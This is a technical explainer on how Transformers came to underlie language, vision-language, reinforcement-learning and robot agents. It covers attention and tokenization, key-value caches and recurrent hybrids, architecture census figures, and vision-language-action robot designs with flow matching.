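# Why Language, Vision, Robot and Reinforcement-Learning Agents Came to Share the Transformer, and What Transfers Between Them

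## How a Transformer reads text, images, rewards and motor commands

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. A token may stand for a piece of a word, a patch of an image, a reward or a motor command. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to translate between languages. Within a few years, researchers had applied it to photographs, recorded video-game play and robot arms.

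The systems the Transformer displaced had little in common. Language systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one step at a time and store what they remember in a fixed-size state. Image systems used convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across a picture, so that each layer combines only neighbouring regions. Controllers for robots and simulated bodies often used small feed-forward networks, which turn a short list of sensor readings into motor commands through a few layers and keep no memory. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks as the established state of the art for language. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described convolutional networks as dominant in vision.

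### Agents, policies and reinforcement learning

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a loop. A policy, here a neural network, maps the agent's internal state to an action. The environment then returns a new observation, and the agent updates its state. A chatbot is an agent in this sense, as a robot is, because it takes in the user's messages as observations and its replies are actions.

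An agent's simplest internal state is a record of everything it has observed and done. Working with this record takes a lot of time and memory, so designers have usually compressed it. Transformers mostly keep the record, while recurrent networks compress it, which affects how much time and memory each needs.

In reinforcement learning, a number called the reward measures how well the agent is doing, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, known as the return. Many methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours policies that reach the goal sooner.

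In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data by trying actions and observing the rewards, and it updates its policy as it goes. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, possibly produced by another policy, and acts in the environment only after training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful because trial and error is expensive on a robot and dangerous in a hospital or a car. The main difficulty, they write, is that a new policy will meet situations and choose actions that the recorded data do not cover. Behaviour cloning, which is simpler still, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions and needs no reward.

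A fixed record of behaviour, like a body of text, is a sequence that a network can learn to continue.

### One layer, step by step

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that was 512 entries long in the original model. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so the network adds information about each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

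In the attention part, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence. Each product is a score. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The result for the token is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

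Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The division by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 a typical score is about 8 in size. Scores that far apart would put nearly all the weight on a single token and leave almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the matrices. Vaswani and colleagues offered this as a suspicion about why unscaled attention did worse with long keys.

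Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the plain numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2.

A model that generates text has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone, but training runs all positions through the network at once. The causal mask keeps each position from using later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. If the third token in the example came later in the sequence, masking it would change the weights on the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The network can therefore learn from a prediction at every position in a single pass over the sequence.

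Using one set of weights per token is imprecise, because averaging blurs whatever it combines. The original model therefore ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own matrices and used keys 64 entries long. The layer joined the heads' outputs and mapped them back to 512 entries.

The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network applied to each token separately, with the same parameters at every position. In the original model, it widened each token's vector to 2,048 entries and then narrowed it again. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes the information at each token.

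Around both parts runs a residual connection, which adds a part's output to its input. In the form that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size, a whole layer is

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Each layer thus adds a correction to a running vector, and the original information has a direct path to the top of the stack. In a language model, a linear layer and a softmax then turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

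### Turning other data into tokens

These equations don't depend on what the vectors represent. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a robot controller from the company Physical Intelligence, uses "token" for any slot in the sequence, whether it holds a word from a fixed list or a vector of continuous measurements. Most of the work of adapting the Transformer to a new field has gone into turning that field's data into tokens.

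For images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut a picture of H by W pixels into squares P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. They flattened each patch into a list of numbers and multiplied it by a learned matrix. A colour patch 16 pixels wide holds 768 numbers, and a 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches of that size. Using every pixel as a token would have given 50,176 tokens and about 2.5 billion pairs for attention to score. Apart from the cutting, almost nothing in their model encodes that a picture has two dimensions, so the model has to learn from data which patches are adjacent, whereas a convolutional network has this built in.

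A vision-language model (VLM) joins such an image encoder to a language model. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes an open VLM with about three billion parameters. An existing image encoder, SigLIP, turns a 224-pixel image into 256 tokens, and a single linear layer maps these to the width of the word vectors in Gemma, an existing language model. The image tokens come before the text. Image and prompt tokens can all attend to one another, and the causal mask applies only to the answer. Higher resolution takes more computation because it produces more tokens. Its successor, *PaliGemma 2* (2024), reports that patches 14 pixels wide produce 1,024 tokens for a 448-pixel image and 4,096 for an 896-pixel image.

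An agent should choose actions with future rewards in mind. For offline reinforcement learning, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the network the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. Each time step becomes three tokens, for return-to-go, state and action. If a recorded game gave rewards of 2, 0 and 1 over three steps, the returns-to-go are 3, 1 and 1. The network learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. At run time, the operator sets a target for the total reward, the network produces an action, and the program subtracts the reward received from the target. For most of the Atari games tested, the network received the last 30 steps, or 90 tokens.

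Motor commands are usually continuous numbers, which can be rounded to turn them into tokens. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind system that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real arm. Its text tokens are numbered 0 to 31,999. Continuous readings and joint torques are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then divided into 1,024 equal bins numbered 32,000 to 33,023. A scaled torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. To act, the network generates one token at a time until the command is complete. The program then converts the tokens back into torques and adds the next observation to the end of the sequence.

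*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) went further and wrote robot commands in tokens that a VLM already had. Each command consists of six numbers for the gripper's movement and rotation, one for its opening, and one for whether to stop. The first seven are continuous and each falls into one of 256 bins, so a command is a short string of integers. During robot tasks, the model can choose only valid action tokens. *OmniActor* (2025) similarly puts robot movements and graphical-interface operations into a shared vocabulary.

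π0, a controller by Black and colleagues, avoids the rounding. It plans 50 future commands at a time and gives each its own token, which holds continuous values. It generates these values through flow matching. They start as random noise, and a smaller network attached to the VLM, called the action expert, predicts which direction to shift them. Ten such passes turn the noise into a usable movement. Flow matching changes how the model produces its output, but the layers in between are still ordinary attention and feed-forward layers.

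Robot models still handle joint positions and actions in different ways. π0 feeds in the robot's joint positions as a single continuous token. Its successor, *π0.5* (2025), writes them as discrete tokens and trains on both rounded and continuous versions of the same actions, with a mask that stops one version from leaking into the other. *Rho* (2026) keeps the joint positions out of the backbone's sequence and passes them directly to the action expert.

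### Counting the tokens in a robot's input

A π0-style model controlling a robot with two cameras receives two images, each 224 by 224 pixels. It divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches 14 pixels wide and turns each patch into one token, which makes 256 tokens per image and 512 for both. An instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" might take another 12 tokens. One more token holds the robot's joint positions and 50 hold its future actions, for a total of 575.

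If every token attends to every token, each attention head in each layer scores 575 × 575 = 330,625 pairs. π0 scores 303,851, because its mask keeps the images and the instruction from attending to the joint positions or the actions, and the joint positions from attending to the actions. Images make up nearly nine tenths of the sequence, and the instruction about two per cent. A third camera would raise the number of tokens by 45 per cent, to 831, and more than double the number of pairs.

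### Growing memory and fixed memory

Only the action tokens change during π0's ten passes, so the program computes the keys and values of the other 525 tokens once, stores them in a key-value cache, and reuses them in each pass. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the action expert of π0.5 as a smaller Transformer that attends to the backbone's cache.

Language models depend on the same technique. After producing a token, a model keeps that token's key and value in every layer, and it compares the query of each later token with all the stored keys. The cache grows in proportion to the text's length, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. According to Black and colleagues, the language model inside π0 has 18 layers and stores one key and one value of 256 numbers each per layer, or 9,216 numbers per token. Caching the robot's 525 tokens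 therefore takes 4.8 million numbers, while a document of 100,000 tokens would take about 920 million.

A recurrent layer keeps a state that does not grow. In one simple modern form the state is a matrix S, and each new token adds the product of its key and its value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

To read from the state S, the layer multiplies it by the current query, which gives the sum of (kᵢ · qₜ)vᵢ over all tokens i up to the present one. This is attention without the softmax and the scaling. Dropping the softmax lets the layer add up the tokens' contributions in advance and discard the individual tokens. With keys and values of 256 numbers each, S has 65,536 entries however long the sequence is, while a key-value cache of the same width reaches that size after 128 tokens and keeps growing. However, the tokens overlap in S, so the layer cannot look up every earlier token exactly. Current versions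 manage the space with learned gates. In Gated DeltaNet, which Raschka explains in a guide to recent language-model designs, one gate fades the old contents and another sets how strongly a new value changes the state.

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the computation in an attention layer at about n²d for n tokens of width d, and in a recurrent layer of the kind then in use at about nd². Attention therefore needs less computation when n is smaller than d. With 575 tokens and π0's width of 2,048, it needs roughly 28% as much. Those recurrent layers also had to process tokens in order, whereas attention handles all positions of a training sequence at once. Attention's advantage in computation shrinks and eventually reverses as sequences grow, which matters for long documents, long videos and agents that run for hours.

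Hybrids are a response to that shift. They keep some full-attention layers, which can access individual earlier tokens, and replace the rest with recurrent layers. For example, the language model Qwen3-Next uses full attention in 12 of its 48 layers.

### A strict and a broad definition

Whether a hybrid is still a Transformer, and how far different agents have converged, depend on the definition of a Transformer. Under the strict definition, a Transformer uses softmax attention in every layer. This is close to the wording of "Attention Is All You Need", which describes its network as "based solely on attention mechanisms". Under the broad definition, a Transformer is any residual stack that alternates between mixing information across tokens and processing each token separately. The mixing can then be done by attention or by another operation, such as a recurrent update.

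Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model that Raschka also describes, has 52 layers, of which 23 are recurrent, 23 are feed-forward and 6 use attention. It easily passes the broad test but fails the strict one.

The broad definition has a weakness too, because a generous reading of it nearly includes the convolutional networks that the Transformer displaced in vision. Vaswani and colleagues point out that their feed-forward part amounts to two convolutions with a filter one position wide. Many convolutional image networks combine filters of that width with wider ones that mix neighbouring positions, and they also have residual connections. Convergence in the broad sense is therefore easier to find and less surprising. Neither definition covers the training objective, the mask or how data become tokens, so two systems can differ in all of these and still both be Transformers in the strict sense.

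### Shared design, shared weights and shared data

Two systems can share an architecture, trained parameters or training data, and can share any one of these without the others.

Two models share a design when they have the same architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of their two smaller image models from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The base version has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. They then trained the image models on labelled pictures, so these share BERT's architecture but none of its parameters or training examples.

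Two systems share weights when one contains parameters trained for the other. Black and colleagues started the backbone of π0, a robot model that can fold laundry, from the trained PaliGemma model, which Beyer and colleagues had built from trained SigLIP and Gemma models. Most of π0's parameters were therefore first trained on web text and captioned images. Only the action expert, about 300 million of the 3.3 billion parameters, was trained from scratch.

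Networks share data when they are trained on the same material, even if the networks themselves are quite different. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared their image Transformer with a large convolutional network trained on the same set of some 300 million labelled pictures, called JFT-300M. If both networks made the same mistake because of a wrong label in that set, their architectures would not be the cause.

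π0 is built on PaliGemma's parameters, so it can inherit false associations that PaliGemma learned from the web. An image model that shares only its architecture with BERT inherits nothing that BERT learned. Many real systems share architecture, parameters and training data at once, which makes the cause of a success or failure hard to find. Gato shares all three across 604 tasks, so if a skill carried over from one task to another, each could have contributed.

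## What published language and vision-language agents are built from

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers in one field after another adopted the Transformer. Paper counts and published model configurations show what they built, but not why they chose this architecture.

### From translation to general language models

The 2017 translation model had two stacks of layers. An encoder read the source sentence, and each position could attend to every other. A decoder then wrote the translation one token at a time under a causal mask. Later designers often kept only one stack. Google's BERT (2018) is an encoder trained to fill in hidden words, while OpenAI's GPT (2018) is a decoder trained to predict the next token. Google's T5 (2019) kept both stacks and treated every task as turning one text into another. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), models like these achieved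 the best results on virtually all language benchmarks. Most chatbots follow GPT's design because a decoder can continue any text, including a conversation.

*Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks the shift from recurrent models to the Transformer in language-processing papers. The share of recurrent models peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the Transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. At least 46% of the 2022 papers therefore fell into neither category. These figures measure how common each design was in research papers, not how many working systems used it.

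By 2022, researchers had proposed many forms of attention that need less computation, but builders of large models had ignored nearly all of them. Hogarth and Benaich (2022), in *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field, listed nine large language models, including PaLM, Gopher and BLOOM, and wrote that all nine used the original attention layer. GPT-3, also on the list, is a partial exception because some of its layers attend to only part of the earlier text. Hogarth and Benaich suggested that the alternatives save time only on long inputs, make the network less general, and often run no faster in practice.

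### From text to images

Alexey Dosovitskiy was working on convolutional networks at Google when Transformers became the dominant models for language. "We were clearly inspired by what was going on," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (March 2022). His team's Vision Transformer, or ViT, kept most of the 2017 Transformer design and mainly added a step that cuts images into patches. At the start of 2022, an updated ViT ranked second on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, behind a network that combined attention with convolution. Purely convolutional networks barely reached the top ten.

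Researchers had begun to remark on the convergence a few months earlier. In December 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, wrote in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible* that a decade before, people in vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning could not read one another's papers. Now "the neural net architectures across all areas are starting to look identical", he wrote, so researchers could quickly copy an improvement in one area into the others. This was an expert's impression, not a count, and he allowed that in some areas the Transformer was only a strong baseline. Nathan Benaich called the Transformer's spread to almost every machine-learning task the biggest surprise of 2021, according to *State of AI Report* (Mello, 2022), an article about that year's edition of the survey. He had forecast its move into vision but not into chemistry and biology.

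Transformers took over vision less completely than language. *AI's Eyes Evolve* reports that researchers published well over 17,000 papers on vision transformers in 2022, and that combining attention with convolution was a major theme. Hogarth and Benaich did not expect convolutional networks to disappear as abruptly as recurrent ones had, especially from smaller-scale uses. They pointed to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without attention layers that borrows several design choices from vision transformers and competed with them on ImageNet. Even ViT's supporters disagreed about what would come next. Neil Houlsby, who helped develop it, told Quanta that convolutional networks would probably give way to vision transformers or their derivatives, while Atlas Wang of the University of Texas expected future models to use both architectures.

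### Two ways to join vision to language

Until 2022, the leading topics at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, were specific to vision, such as 3D object detection. Vision-language models then rose to second in the conference's cumulative count, with about 124 papers, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Designers add vision to a language model in two main ways.

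One way to give a language model images is to attach a separate image encoder through an adapter. The encoder often comes from contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Given a batch of 1,000 captioned pictures, the training program compares every picture with every caption, a million pairs in all. It then adjusts both encoders so that the 1,000 true pairs score high and the other 999,000 score low. The resulting image vectors already carry information that relates to words, so the adapter can be as simple as PaliGemma's single linear layer.

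This approach lets developers reuse two networks that were expensive to train. Freezing one or both saves computation and preserves what the frozen networks have learned. But the language model receives only the visual information that the encoder passes on. If the encoder's vectors omit the position of a small object, no later layer can recover it.

The other way is early fusion, in which one network learns from text and images together in a single token stream. Image patches may enter as continuous vectors after light processing, as in Gato. Or a separately trained program can replace each patch with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of learned visual patterns. Images then become discrete tokens, like words, and the network can generate them by next-token prediction. Early fusion lets every layer combine the two kinds of information, but developers who train such a network from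 scratch can't build on existing weights.

A model with an adapter typically contains two Transformers that share a design but come from different training runs. In an early-fusion model, the same layers and weights process both text and images. Some systems fall between these two types because their developers attach a ready-made encoder and then train the whole system on mixed sequences.

### How a language model becomes an agent

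A language model only outputs text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary program code that calls the model, runs tools and tracks the task.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness writes a prompt that contains the question, some instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model generates text in an agreed format that requests a tool, such as one that runs the test. The harness runs the test, appends the error message to the sequence and calls the model again on the longer sequence. This time the model might request a tool that opens a file. The loop continues until the model generates a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

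The tool results are the agent's observations and the generated text contains its actions, so the language model serves as the policy. The basic loop changes neither the model's architecture nor its weights. Developers often train a model further for this kind of work, which changes the weights but not the architecture. For WebGPT, an early example that Hogarth and Benaich describe, OpenAI collected demonstrations of people answering questions with a search engine, converted them into text, and trained GPT-3 on them by standard supervised learning. A vision-language model can operate a computer through the same loop, with screenshots as observations and written click positions as actions.

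Agents do strain the architecture in one respect, because the record keeps growing. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each of 20 tool calls adds 1,000, the sequence ends at 22,000 tokens. Under a causal mask, each attention head scores about 2 million token pairs at the start and about 242 million at the end, a 121-fold increase for a sequence 11 times as long.

### The parts most language models now share

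Today's language models differ from the 2017 transformer in many details. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, combined several of these changes, and most open models since have used a similar design.

Pre-normalization rescales the vectors entering each attention or feed-forward layer. The original Transformer instead added each layer's output to its input and then normalized the sum. Most current models use pre-normalization, as the Vision Transformer does, which makes deep networks easier to train. Some don't, such as OLMo 2, which normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the input.

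Rotary position embeddings replace the position information that the original Transformer added to each token's vector. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is 10 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and a key at position 3 by 30. Position affects their dot product only through the 20-degree difference, which is the same for positions 105 and 103, so attention responds to the distance between tokens. Different pairs turn at different speeds to cover short and long distances. The Qwen3.5 configurations in *ArchSpace* (2026) rotate only a quarter of each head's 256 numbers.

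Gated feed-forward layers use three matrices where the original used two:

FeedForward(x) = W₃(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

Here SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so one branch controls how much of the other passes through. Because gating adds a third matrix, designers narrow the layer to keep the number of parameters the same. Two matrices that widen a vector of length d to 4d and back hold 8d² parameters, as do three matrices with an inner width of 8d/3.

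Most models also shrink the key-value cache by having several query heads share one key and one value. The largest Qwen3.5 configuration in *ArchSpace* has 16 query heads but only 2 key-value heads, so its attention layers store an eighth as many keys and values as they would if each query head had its own.

### A census of current designs

Sebastian Raschka collects the architectures of published language models. His gallery held 102 models on 5 September 2026, as Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records, and 138 by early December. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, lists the models that use each mechanism. A model can appear in several of his lists. Placing each model in one category only gives these totals:

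| How the layers mix tokens | September | Added since | December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary attention in every layer | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| Attention only, but windowed, sparse or compressed in at least some layers | 36 | 23 | 59 |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| No attention | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 102 | 36 | 138 |

The top row is an upper limit, because Raschka's table has no separate row for short convolutions, which a few of these models may include.

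Windowed layers attend only to recent tokens. OLMo 3, for example, alternates three layers that use a 4,096-token window with one that uses full attention. In sparse attention, a small extra component selects which earlier tokens a layer uses, and in LongCat-2.5 it selects 2,048. Both methods still use softmax attention, so these models meet the strict definition of a Transformer.

Under that definition, at most 106 of the 138 models (77%) are Transformers, compared with 78% in September. Under the broad definition, all 138 are. Even xLSTM 7B, which has no attention, qualifies because it alternates recurrent mixing with per-token processing. Only 34% of the models use ordinary attention over the whole sequence in every layer, down from 43% in September, and only 3 of the 36 models added since then do. The near-uniformity that Hogarth and Benaich saw in 2022 has therefore ended. The models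 now differ mostly in their attention layers, while the surrounding structure has changed much less.

Hybrids commonly have three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer, as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do. Kimi Linear's developers report up to 75% less key-value cache, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*. This is the expected saving, since only one layer in four keeps a growing cache. Ling-2.6-flash has seven recurrent layers for each attention layer.

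Developers have moved both toward and away from recurrent layers. The Chinese company MiniMax tried linear attention, a form of recurrent layer, and then returned to regular attention. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the team found linear attention adequate for ordinary prompts but inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations, which agents depend on. Kimi Linear nevertheless appeared in October 2025. Of the later Kimi models in the gallery, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code use attention in every layer, while K3 and K3.1 Pro are hybrids.

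The share of models that count as hybrids depends on the definition. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), which classifies 59 releases, counts any model that combines two ways of accessing the sequence, such as windowed and full attention, as a hybrid. By that definition, at least 77 of Raschka's 138 models (56%) would be hybrids, compared with 22% by the definition used here.

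These figures cover only models whose developers have published the design. Raschka works from public reports and configuration files, as he explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, and his lists contain no Claude or Gemini models. The only OpenAI models they include are GPT-2 and the open GPT-OSS models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* also excludes models with too little disclosure from its percentages. Neither count therefore shows whether the leading laboratories use hybrids in their undisclosed models. For models that also accept images, both counts cover only the language part, so they provide no evidence about vision encoders.

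The designs of the 138 models were also not chosen independently. Ember-1, from the company Fireworks, inherited its architecture from Kimi K3, according to *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026). The 59 releases in the other census come from only 14 model families. A census cannot show whether a design is common because it works best, because existing software runs it well, or because a successful team released weights that others could build on.

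### A commercial system without the Transformer

Some companies are building large models without the Transformer. In August 2026, Accelerated Understanding, founded by Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, announced a physics model that uses neural operators instead. An ordinary network usually maps one list of numbers to another, while a neural operator learns to map one function to another, such as the temperature at every point in a room now to the temperature at every point an hour later. This lets the same trained network work with coarse or fine measurements.

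In *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, a Reuters report, Dastin writes that the company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times what flagship models from Anthropic and Google can usually accept. Those pieces are physical data, not words, so the comparison is only of size. The founders did not build the system to understand language, and its first uses include chip design and weather prediction. The system is therefore weak evidence against convergence among language and vision agents, although the company also expects it to power robots.

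## What robot policies are built from, and tests of the alternatives

Researchers adopted the Transformer for robot controllers piece by piece. Early robot Transformers still used convolutional networks to process camera images. Most recent designs start from a pretrained vision-language model and add an action expert to generate movements.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and generates robot commands directly. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) review these models in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* and write that Transformers dominate current designs. Their definition excludes systems in which a model only picks from ready-made skills. It also excludes controllers that take no language instructions, such as one that only keeps a robot upright.

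### Robot Transformers before 2025

CLIPort, one of the earliest VLAs, was convolutional. It combined CLIP's image and text features with a network that chose which object to move and where to put it. According to Kawaharazuka and colleagues, convolutional and small feed-forward designs had difficulty combining different kinds of input and did not scale well. Gato then processed everything with one Transformer, but its robot skills were narrow.

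Google's RT-1 (2022) combined a convolutional network with a Transformer. The convolutional network processed a short series of camera images, a separate encoder turned the instruction into a vector, and a method called FiLM combined the two. For each image feature x, FiLM computes γx + β, where γ and β come from the instruction, so the same picture gives different features for "open the drawer" and "pick up the can". Another module compressed the result into a few tokens. From these, a decoder-only Transformer produced all parts of a robot command at once, with each part rounded. Google trained RT-1 on 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks.

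RT-2 (2023) replaced this assembly with a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) that outputs actions as tokens from its existing vocabulary. Google trained it on web images and text and on RT-1's robot data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues write that the VLM-based design has since become standard for vision-language-action models. Policies built this way share both their design and trained weights with VLMs.

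Two open systems, OpenVLA and Octo, followed in 2024. OpenVLA kept RT-2's approach. Its developers took a VLM based on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and trained all of it further on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many kinds of robot. Octo used separate networks instead of a VLM backbone. A text encoder processed the instruction, a convolutional network processed the images, and a Transformer combined the results. A diffusion model then produced a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. OpenVLA outperformed both RT-2 and Octo, according to the review. The systems differed in training data as well as design, so the result does not show how much using a VLM helped.

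π0 joined the two approaches later that year, with a VLM backbone like OpenVLA's and movements generated from noise, as in Octo. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, describe a general shift from action tokens to diffusion or flow matching. Speed is one reason. RT-2's commands have eight parts, so a plan of 50 commands would take 400 tokens, each requiring another pass through the whole model. π0 runs its backbone once and its small action expert ten times.

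### Flow matching, step by step

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Let a₁ be a series of actions from a demonstration, and let a₀ be an equally long series of random numbers. For any t between 0 and 1, the point

aₜ = t a₁ + (1 − t) a₀

lies on the straight line from the noise to the true actions. As t grows, aₜ moves along this line with constant velocity a₁ − a₀.

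During training, the program picks a demonstration, draws random values for a₀ and t, and computes aₜ. The network v receives aₜ, t and the observation o, which includes the images and the instruction. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

‖v(aₜ, t, o) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

The demonstration is not available when the robot acts. The program therefore draws fresh noise, sets t to 0, and repeatedly moves a small distance δ in the predicted direction:

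aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ v(aₜ, t, o)

With δ = 0.1, reaching t = 1 takes ten steps. Some papers put the noise at t = 1 and the actions at t = 0, which reverses the sign of the target but leaves the method unchanged.

Suppose an action is a single number, the true action is 0.6 and the noise is −1. At t = 0.25, the point on the line is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.6, and the target velocity is 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6. If the network predicts this velocity exactly, a step of 0.25 moves the point to −0.6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = −0.2, which is the point on the line at t = 0.5. Two more such steps reach the true action, 0.6.

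Flow matching would need only a single step if every prediction were exact, but demonstrations often disagree. Suppose half of them steer left around a cup, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. A network trained to predict the action directly under squared error would learn the average, 0, and the robot would hit the cup. Flow matching has the same problem at t = 0. The noise a₀ carries no information about which side the demonstrator chose, so the best prediction of a₁ − a₀ is −a₀, and one full step would also land on 0.

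Smaller steps avoid this because the current point gradually becomes informative. Suppose it has reached 0.3 at t = 0.5. A rightward demonstration could have produced this point only from noise of −0.4, and a leftward one only from noise of 1.6. Under a standard normal distribution, −0.4 is about 3.3 times as likely as 1.6. The average velocity is therefore about 0.5 to the right, so the next step moves the point further right. The process ends near one side or the other, depending on the noise it started from. However, the action expert has to run several times for each movement.

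### Robot systems in 2026

Several VLAs now use Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models as their backbone. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one system that both handles objects and navigates buildings, tasks that usually have separate models. The system's action expert is a Diffusion Transformer, a stack of Transformer layers that takes noisy data as input and uses the time t to scale and shift the vectors in each layer.

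This action expert always outputs a table of numbers of the same size. The first columns hold the gripper's movement for a robot arm, or two displacements and a turn for a mobile robot. A mask removes the unused columns from the training error, and a sentence in the prompt identifies the robot, its number of arms and how often it receives commands. The system therefore doesn't need a separate output layer for each robot. The backbone was already trained but the action expert was not, so the team first taught the expert to generate movements from text alone, then added images.

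The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the same team, describes a VLA for handling objects that has the same backbone and a smaller Diffusion Transformer. The Diffusion Transformer's layers alternate between attending to image tokens and text tokens, and it generates a movement in four steps.

Other developers combine several models. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) describes a robot system for household tasks that last several minutes. A low-level VLA based on Qwen3.5-2B moves the robot, while a version of Qwen3.5-9B writes the next subtask and keeps a written record of what the robot has done. When the 9B model's confidence is low, it proposes several subtasks, an image generator predicts the scene each would produce, a second version of Qwen3.5-9B scores the predictions, and a third chooses one. On three tasks with ten trials each, this search raised the number of successes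 from 16 to 23 out of 30.

The written record mattered most in a cooking task. Salt barely changes how a dish looks, so policies without the record tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out. Each of the four policies that received only the full instruction failed all ten trials, while the system with the record succeeded in four.

Ma and colleagues point out that standard VLAs mainly predict actions from the current observation. These models use attention to combine camera images, words and planned movements at one moment. Long memory, one of the Transformer's main strengths in language, therefore does little to explain why roboticists adopted it. Developers who add memory often keep it compact. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes Tencent's HyVLA-0.5, whose image encoder attends to several past frames but passes only the current frame's tokens to the backbone.

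The published designs differ mainly in how the action expert reads the backbone:

| System | Backbone | Action expert | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | Transformer, 312 million parameters | Attends to the backbone's stored keys and values |
| Qwen-VLA | Qwen3.5-4B | Diffusion Transformer, 1.15 billion parameters | Processes the backbone's output and the actions as one sequence |
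| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B | Diffusion Transformer, 10 layers | Attends to the output of the last layer |
| τ0-VLA, low level | Qwen3.5-2B | Parallel Transformer | Shares attention with the backbone's full-attention layers |
| HyVLA-0.5 | Hy-Embodied-0.5, 4 billion parameters | Parallel Transformer | Shares attention with the backbone |

Google DeepMind has disclosed less about its Gemini Robotics models. In July, Parada (2026) presented three models in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. One is a VLA that controls humanoids and two-armed robots. Another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a VLM that plans the steps of a task, directs the VLA much as a language-model agent calls tools, and tracks progress. In the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA could itself divide a long task into shorter segments, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

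The third model, a smaller VLA, runs on the robot's own computer. According to its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it is based on Google's Gemma models, the family that also supplied the language part of PaliGemma. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version as the company's most capable VLA. The July announcement and the version 2.5 product page describe what the robots can do but not the networks' layers. They are evidence that Google builds robot policies around vision and language, but not that these policies are Transformers in the strict sense.

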